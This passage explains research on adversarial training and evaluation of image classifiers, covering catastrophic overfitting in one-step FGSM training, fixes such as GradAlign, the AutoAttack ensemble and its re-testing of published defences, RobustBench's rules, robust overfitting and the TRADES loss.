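Wong and colleagues concluded that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training. Their FGSM result matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD in 2017, but a PGD run by Wong's group scored 4.6 points higher than their FGSM run. The one-step attack also accounts for only part of the speed-up. Wong's group measured 83 hours of training with the 2017 code. A different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic cut PGD training to 69 minutes, and replacing PGD with FGSM then cut the time to 12 minutes.

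Still, a verification program proved that a small MNIST network trained with random-start FGSM was robust, with 96.8% accuracy at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two networks with 0.0% in the table failed partway through training. Under FGSM training, a network typically gains robustness for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then loses it within one or two. Wong and colleagues named this loss catastrophic overfitting.

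Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a one-step training run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This was about as high as clean accuracy, so FGSM had almost no effect. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

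The collapse also affects the training images, unlike the gradual loss of test robustness that can occur in long PGD training. A five-step PGD attack on a single training batch is enough to detect the collapse. Stopping training just before it happens is a poor remedy. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the resulting model had 38.9% accuracy under PGD but only 71.1% on clean images.

### How a full step overshoots

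A made-up example shows how a network can resist FGSM and fail under PGD. Let t be the distance moved along the FGSM direction, from 0 at the original image to 1 at the limit, and let the margin loss be

g(t) = −0.5 + 3t(1 − t)

The slope at t = 0 is 3, so the linear approximation predicts a margin loss of 2.5 at t = 1. The true value there is −0.5, the same as at the original image, so the network classifies the FGSM image correctly. At t = 0.5, however, g is +0.25 and the network is wrong. PGD with steps of 0.25 succeeds on its first step. One-step training uses only the image at t = 1, so its loss does not penalize the errors between the two endpoints.

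Wong and colleagues found signs of such humps in a collapsed network. PGD's successful changes to individual pixels tended to lie between zero and the limit, whereas on a network that had not collapsed they were mostly close to the limit.

Overshooting along a straight line only partly explains the collapse, because the gradient's direction also becomes unreliable. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the limit. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

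They also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, where they could see the cause. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small differences between neighbouring pixels. Slight noise then switched on many of the network's ReLU units, which completely changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

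### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought random starts work by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network doesn't train on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD training with every change set to +ε or −ε. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the variety was not necessary.

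Their own explanation is that a random start makes the change shorter. Some entries start on the far side of zero and do not reach the limit in one step. For an image with d values and a step size α, the mean squared ℓ2 length of the change is

d · (−α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3)

With α = 1.25ε, the expected squared length of the perturbation is 0.79dε², compared with dε² for plain FGSM. The error of the linear approximation grows roughly with the squared length, so it shrinks by about a fifth. If this is why the random start helps, plain FGSM with a slightly smaller step should do just as well. At ε = 8/255, a step of 7/255 gives about the same length as the random start. Training with that step gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full step (all with early stopping).

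Slightly shorter perturbations only move the collapse to a larger perturbation limit. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was 0% at 10/255. On ImageNet, the random start may do harm. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training reached 20.6%, although each method was run only once.

### The gradient alignment penalty

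Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds the cosine to the training objective:

minimise over θ: E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · (1 − cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))) ]

Here δ is the FGSM change, η is a random point within the limit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not their sizes, and is zero when they point the same way. It therefore discourages the bending that makes FGSM fail, without requiring a multi-step attack. A penalty on gradient size also prevented the collapse at 8/255, but at 16/255 it gave only 13.6% accuracy on average, with large differences between runs.

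The table shows CIFAR-10 results without early stopping, averaged over five runs. Each network was tested at its training limit with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
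| PGD, two steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign was the only one-step method that worked at 16/255, and it did not collapse even at 32/255. Two-step PGD collapsed in some runs at 16/255, so multi-step training can also collapse if the steps are few and large. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's accuracy to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255, which is still far from a collapse.

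GradAlign's main drawback is that it trains about three times slower than plain FGSM, because differentiating its penalty means differentiating through a gradient. At 8/255, two-step PGD is faster than GradAlign and slightly more robust, so GradAlign is worth the extra time only at larger perturbation limits.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Later methods get closer to PGD training at a lower cost. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained a ResNet-18 with more than twenty methods under the same conditions, three times each, at a limit of 8/255. They kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy under PGD, so a run that collapses late does not score zero. These are some of the AutoAttack results:

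| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 94 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 49 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 43 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 117 minutes |

N-FGSM uses larger random noise and, according to *SORA*, leaves out the clipping step. It nearly matches GradAlign in a third of the time. LIET (2025) removes label information during training, an idea related to the label leaking reported in 2016. It comes within half a point of PGD training on both datasets in well under half the time. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It does well on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100, so success on one dataset is weak evidence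 that a method is stable.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. The trigger would be the FGSM pattern. This comparison also fits with label leaking.

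Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% robust accuracy throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Robust accuracy fell by about three quarters, but the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, so it does little to push the network back toward the robust weights. The loss may be less flat than this suggests, because Pan trained with softened labels, which keep even a perfect network's loss at about 1.5. A change of 7.5% could therefore be a considerable share of the loss that training can still remove.

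To counter collapse, Pan reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD dropped more than 8 points below its best. He added these resets to a one-step method that penalises differences between the logits for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none collapsed with them. Average AutoAttack accuracy with resets was 50.45%, level with PGD training at about half the computation. On CIFAR-100 the combination reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD training, but no resets occurred, so the gain came from the one-step method.

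There is little evidence for the resets themselves. They occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs, and four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets are also very sensitive to timing. In the run that needed them, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the first reset by an epoch and lowered final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%. Resets also cannot make plain FGSM training work, because the running average eventually drifts away from the robust weights too.

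## AutoAttack and a common benchmark (2020)

Hand-made attacks had exposed many weak defences by 2020, but an expert had to build a new attack for each defence. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen proposed a check that takes less effort, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack consists of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every network. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

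### Two faults in ordinary PGD

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, but the best size differs a great deal between networks. With 100 steps and five restarts, PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced the accuracy of a network from Shafahi and colleagues' "free" adversarial training to 44.5% with steps of ε/10, and to 48.8% with steps of 2ε. For a network trained with feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 67.4% and 57.3%. Using ε/10 for both networks would have overstated the second one's accuracy by ten points.

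Running PGD for more iterations does not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with seven step sizes on four adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small step sizes, which did not reach a higher loss in the end.

The other fault is the vanishing cross-entropy gradient that had already misled attacks on defensive distillation. The gradient with respect to the image is

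(p(y) − 1) · ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) · ∇z(i)

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the true class's logit is 100 higher than every other logit, all the factors in this formula are around e^−100, or 4 × 10^−44. Networks usually run in single precision, a number format whose ordinary range ends near 10^−38, so the computed gradient is zero. PGD then stays where it is. Part of the gradient disappears much earlier. Single precision keeps only about seven digits, so p(y) rounds to exactly 1 once the true class leads by about 17. The attack then loses the term that would lower the true class's logit.

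Multiplying all the logits by a large constant increases the top logit's lead over the others without changing any prediction. One CIFAR-10 network in the study had logits so large that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. It classified 81.3% of clean images correctly and 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD far more effective, and an attack with a different loss cut accuracy to 41.2%.

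### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It works like this:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε and take one ordinary PGD step.
2. From the current point x, compute the point z that an ordinary PGD step of size η would reach, including the projection.
3. Move to x + 0.75(z − x) + 0.25(x − x′), where x′ is the previous point, and project the result back inside the limit.
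4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. If so, go back to the best point on record and continue from there.
6. Return to line 2 until the steps run out.

The term 0.25(x − x′) is momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. At a checkpoint, the attack halves η if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
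- The attack kept η unchanged at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition catches attacks that go round in circles, with several small rises followed by one large fall.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early steps are long enough to cross the allowed region, and the later ones refine the best point found. At ε = 8/255, a run that halves η at every checkpoint reduces it from 16/255 to 0.0625/255.

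The two-pixel example used earlier to explain PGD shows what momentum does. The margin loss there was g(a, b) = −0.4 + 0.5a + b(0.1 − a), and the attack succeeds when g is positive. With a fixed step of 2ε, ordinary PGD goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), then to (−1, −1), and then back and forth between those two corners forever. Auto-PGD begins with the same step size:

| Step | Point an ordinary step would reach | Point after momentum | g |
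|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | −0.40 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −0.80 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.61 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (0.375, 0.375) | −0.32 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) | 0.55 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.00 |

Momentum shortens each reversal, so the attack lands inside the square, where the gradient points toward the best corner. The attack reaches that corner before the first checkpoint.

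Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. On most of the networks where it did worse, PGD worked best with the very long step of 2ε. Those networks probably mask their gradients, so nearly random jumps work better than following the gradient.

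With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 54.84% under the best single PGD setting to 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the margin loss lowered the average to 49.46%, so the choice of loss mattered several times as much as the choice of step size.

### The difference-of-logits ratio

The margin loss avoids softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. In principle, a network with extreme logits could mask that gradient as well. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits, and called the result the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss:

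DLR = −( z(y) − [largest z(i) with i ≠ y] ) / ( [highest logit] − [third-highest logit] )

Suppose a network gives four classes the logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the true class has the 5. The margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2, and the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The network's answer stays the same if all four logits are ten times as large or if each is higher by 10, but the three losses respond differently:

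| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
| 15, 13, 11, 10 | 0.149 | −2 | −0.5 |

For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the network is wrong. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving the attack no gradient to follow. This choice also favours changes that bring a single rival class close to the true one. In the example, raising the second-highest logit from 3 to 4 raises the loss to −0.25, but raising the third-highest from 1 to 2 lowers it to −0.67.

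With Auto-PGD, the DLR loss reduced average accuracy over the 43 networks to 48.53%, about a point lower than the margin loss did. On some networks the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than the DLR loss did, and it never beat the DLR loss by more than 5 points. AutoAttack uses cross-entropy as well as the DLR loss because cross-entropy can be the stronger of the two. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, five runs of Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 44.56% with cross-entropy and 46.0% with the DLR loss.

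### Aiming at each wrong class

An attack on the margin or DLR loss pushes the image toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. There may be no allowed perturbation that raises that class above the true one, even though another class that starts slightly behind it could overtake the true class. A targeted attack avoids this problem by aiming at one chosen class t for the whole run. AutoAttack runs targeted Auto-PGD nine times per image, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. These are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 in ImageNet.

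The targeted version of the loss replaces the runner-up with t and changes the denominator:

Targeted DLR = −( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( [highest] − ([third-highest] + [fourth-highest]) / 2 )

Without that change, the loss would stay at −1 whenever t was the third-highest class. For logits of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with the third class as the target, the changed loss is −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0.5) = −0.89, and it can vary with the logits.

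The targeted attack gave lower accuracy than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 44.28% accuracy under the targeted attack and 46.03% under the untargeted one. The difference was larger for a network trained with "sensible adversarial learning", which had 35.9% accuracy under the targeted attack and 48.4% under the untargeted one.

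### FAB and Square

AutoAttack also includes two older attacks, because different attacks tend to fail on different networks. One is the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). While PGD looks for the highest loss within a given limit ε, FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The tester then checks whether that change is within ε.

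FAB treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat near the current image, moves toward the closest point on that flat surface, and repeats the calculation from there. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the estimated distance to the boundary is the true class's lead over the target divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of that lead. For example, if the lead is 0.6 and each of the 3,072 entries in its gradient has an absolute value of 0.01, the estimated distance is 0.6/30.72 = 0.0195, or about 5/255. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can probably cross that boundary. Because the calculation uses logits, a saturated softmax does not affect it. The original version needs a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a version with nine target classes.

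The Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and others, needs no gradients. It repeatedly picks a random square in the image, shifts the colours inside it by the full ε up or down, and keeps the change only if it helps. The attack checks this by comparing the true class's logit with the highest of the others, according to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024). *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) reports that the side of the square shrinks on a fixed schedule, and that the square shape suits convolutional filters, which process small patches of neighbouring pixels. AutoAttack allows the attack 5,000 queries per image, starting with squares that cover about 80% of the image.

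Square is the weakest of the four attacks on most networks, but AutoAttack includes it for networks whose gradients are useless. The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, makes a network's output jump at tiny changes to the image. A network with this defence kept 32.3% accuracy under the targeted DLR attack and its full clean accuracy of 79.3% under FAB, but Square cut its accuracy to 20.4%. Square was also the most effective attack on MNIST. It reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.6%, while both Auto-PGD attacks left it at 90.6%. That network's threshold filters have zero gradients at dark pixels, which probably explains the difference.

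The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. An image still labeled correctly after all four has been tested with 1,000 steps of Auto-PGD, 900 steps of FAB and 5,000 queries from Square.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from papers at leading conferences in 2018 to 2020. For 48 of the networks, accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. It was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight of those. The exception was a network whose designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps each and reported 52.81% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 52.84% with far less computation.

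These are the results for eight of the CIFAR-10 networks, at a limit of 8/255 or 0.031:

| Defence | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% |
| One-step training from a random start | 46.1% | 45.9% | 43.2% | 43.7% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
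| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| A replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |

The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. It never left a network's accuracy more than 12 points higher than the best single attack did, while the largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for the cross-entropy attack. Combining the attacks also helps where several work about equally well, because they succeed on different images. On the network with bilateral adversarial training, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 29.1%, and the four together reduced it to 26.9%.

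Most adversarially trained networks lost little accuracy. The drop was between 2.9 and 4.7 points for PGD training, TRADES, random-start FGSM training, free adversarial training and three other CIFAR-10 networks trained in similar ways. By contrast, the accuracy of the ensemble diversity defence at a perturbation limit of 0.02 fell from over 30% to about 1% or less, with or without adversarial training.

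Networks described as adversarially trained could still have unreliable scores. Five of the 13 networks with drops of more than 10 points came from papers whose titles present the method as a form of adversarial training or learning, and those five lost between 23 and 40 points. Their clean accuracy was unusually high, at 90% to 93%. Their accuracy was 57% to 71% under the cross-entropy attack, but only 30% to 38% under the targeted DLR attack. Their designers had changed the attack used in training, which seems to have made the cross-entropy gradient less useful for attacking them. Under the full AutoAttack, their accuracy was 27% to 37%, far higher than that of most defences at the bottom of the table but well below the 44% for ordinary PGD training.

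Larger drops also occurred outside CIFAR-10. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network fell from a reported 28.1% to 18.95%. Weak attacks may not explain every gap, because some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few of the networks.

They also tested nine cases of networks with random components, averaging 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD. Accuracy under AutoAttack was again lower than reported in every case, by more than 10 points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, it fell from the reported 52.8% to 26.3% on 1,000 images. Tramèr and colleagues' hand-designed attack on ME-Net had reduced accuracy to 32%, so AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks was not always weaker than an attack designed by experts, although the two teams may have tested different copies of the network.

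Researchers usually cannot tell how far these scores exceed the true robust accuracy, but they can bound the gap for one MNIST network. Its designers trained it so that a verification program could prove its answers correct under attack, and the program did so for 93.32% of the digits. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the digits.

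### Three years of attacks on one network

No network shows the effect of better attacks as well as the CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues opened to public attack in 2017. It has the same design as the wide network in their 2017 paper, which had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, but it appears to come from a separate training run. While its weights were secret, the best of the organisers' own attacks left 63.39%. They made the images for that attack with PGD on another adversarially trained network. After the release of the weights, accuracy fell as follows:

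| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | FGSM | 55.55% |
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| August 2018 | PGD, 20 steps, ten restarts | 45.21% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) introduced MultiTargeted, which runs PGD against each wrong class in turn, much as AutoAttack does with the targeted DLR loss. FAB had also held first place on the leaderboard for a time between August 2018 and August 2019.

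More than two years of attacks with access to the weights lowered accuracy by three points. MultiTargeted and AutoAttack use different losses and step rules, but their results are within 0.01 points of each other. This agreement suggests that other gradient attacks would lower accuracy on this network only slightly further. It is weaker evidence about entirely different kinds of attack, since Square, the only one of these that doesn't use gradients, left accuracy at 53.1% when run alone.

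The companion MNIST network has a similar history. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from a reported 89.62% to 88.50%, but Gowal and colleagues had already reached 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning its settings by hand. An attack with fixed settings gives up a little strength in exchange for convenience. (Later attacks have also beaten AutoAttack on other networks, usually by small margins.)

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out in *RobustBench* that researchers routinely test new attacks on Mądry and colleagues' networks and on TRADES, and that some attacks may have become fitted to those few targets. On the CIFAR-10 network, the gap between the two best attacks was 0.03 points, which is weak evidence of which would do better on other networks. One purpose of RobustBench is to offer a wider choice of targets, and by 2021 it had over 80 robust networks for download.

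### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench grew out of Croce and Hein's own table of AutoAttack results. It fixes the limits in advance, at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, so that designers cannot pick a limit that suits their defence. It also accepts a network only if it meets three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero.
- It gives the same output every time it processes the same image.
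- It does not run an optimisation loop while classifying, as many purification defences do.

Each condition excludes a kind of defence that Athalye and colleagues had broken in 2018 with attacks adapted to it. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences rarely add much real robustness and that no standard test works reliably on them. They concede that the conditions could bias the leaderboard by excluding a robust defence that breaks one of them, and have offered to drop the conditions if someone develops a reliable test.

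Designers must also publish a paper describing their method and share the trained weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, based on its designers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark the score as unverified and may remove it later. They also mark networks trained on extra data, which have a clear advantage.

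When a test is fixed and public, designers may adjust a defence, deliberately or not, until its attacks fail. To guard against this, the organisers encourage outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. They also list the lowest accuracy found next to the AutoAttack score. AutoAttack itself prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the three gradient-based attacks reached. Athalye and colleagues listed a black-box attack outperforming white-box ones as a sign of gradient masking.

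The k-winners-take-all network was the reason for this warning, and in 2021 it was still the only leaderboard entry to have triggered it. AutoAttack had reduced the network's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, but that figure was also too high, since accuracy fell to 7.4% when the organisers ran Square 30 times instead of once. Boytsov and colleagues' front end would have triggered the same warning.

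The warning depends on Square succeeding where the gradient attacks fail, so it doesn't flag a network that resists all four attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness. The ban on randomness excludes some of these designs, including Boytsov and colleagues' random combination of networks. When a deterministic network defeats both kinds of attack, the leaderboard relies on someone taking the time to build an adaptive attack.

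## More data, larger networks and slow gains (2018–2026)

Under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network has 44.0% accuracy, and the best networks of 2024 and 2025 have about 75%. Most of that rise came from training on more images. This fits the main weakness of the 2017 network, whose robustness on its training images did not carry over to new ones.

### How many examples robustness needs

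In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found the same gap on CIFAR-10. Their network had 47% accuracy on attacked test images, about 50 points below its accuracy on attacked training images. They suspected that the training set was too small and studied this in an artificial task simple enough for proofs.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input of d numbers is

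x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each entry is normal and independent, with a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved three things, leaving constant factors aside:

- One training example is enough to learn a classifier with a clean error of at most 1%.
- About ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1% under an ℓ∞ limit ε, for ε up to 1/4.
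- With σ at the top of its range and fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every learning method has an average robust error of almost one half.

A made-up case shows how extra training examples improve accuracy under attack. Let d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.25, with every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights w of a linear classifier. With one example, each weight is the correct ±1 plus noise six times as large. On a clean input, the noise mostly cancels across the 10,000 entries, and the classifier is right about 99.7% of the time. But an attacker can lower the true class's score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so every noisy weight helps the attack, whatever its sign. The typical score is 10,000 and the attack removes about 12,100, so accuracy falls to about 28%. Averaging four examples halves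 the noise, so the attack removes only 6,300 and accuracy under attack rises to 97%.

Four examples is a small number, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows with the size of the input. If the input has a hundred times as many entries, robust accuracy requires ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

We can infer little from this result about how many photographs a network needs, because photographs are not drawn from two normal distributions. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data, using a second task in which every entry of the input is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each entry back to +1 or −1 does not. The threshold filters in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network do much the same. On MNIST, building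 thresholds into the network greatly reduced the number of training digits needed for robustness.

### Robust overfitting

Longer training does not close the gap between training and test images, and after a point it widens it. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, to a tenth after epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The figures below are for PGD, not AutoAttack:

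| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Under PGD, best epoch | Under PGD, end of training | Clean, best epoch | Clean, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly on the first three datasets, so a trainer who watched only clean accuracy would miss the problem. The ImageNet drop is the least certain figure. It comes from further training of a published network, and final accuracy had a standard deviation of nine points.

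A robustly overfitted network fails against PGD on new images but, unlike a network that has collapsed in one-step training, still resists it on its training images.

The simplest remedy is to stop early. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a small ResNet-18 reached 53.1%, almost the same as the 53.3% of its best epoch. Early stopping also changed the standing of newer training methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, well above plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% under the same attack with the same architecture, and that TRADES fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Much of its apparent advantage had come from stopping at a good moment. (They chose these best epochs on the test set, which flatters both methods a little.)

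Larger networks also overfit, though their best accuracy is higher. Doubling the width of the wide ResNet raised its best accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2%, but it still lost seven points by the end of training. Penalties on the weights and two ways of altering the training images, cutout and mixup, did no better than early stopping. Only extra images clearly helped. With 500,000 unlabelled photographs added, the ResNet-18 reached 59.8% at its best epoch, though accuracy swung by almost ten points from epoch to epoch.

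### The TRADES loss

Most work with extra images trains with TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting robust error into two parts. One part is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack. The other is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. The loss has a term for each, here in the form that later work commonly uses:

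minimise over θ: E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

L is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such lists, p and p′. It is the sum over classes of p(i) · log(p(i)/p′(i)), which is zero when the lists agree and grows as they differ more. PGD finds δ, but it has to start from a little random noise because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0 and its gradient there is zero.

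The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the training loses in exchange for stable predictions. Suppose, in a two-class task, network A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.5 under attack, and network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. A has the lower cross-entropy (0.11 against 0.36), and B has the lower divergence (0.02 against 0.37). With β = 0.1, the total loss is 0.14 for A and 0.36 for B, so training favors A. With β = 6, the totals are 2.31 and 0.49, so training favors B.

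Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031:

| β | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

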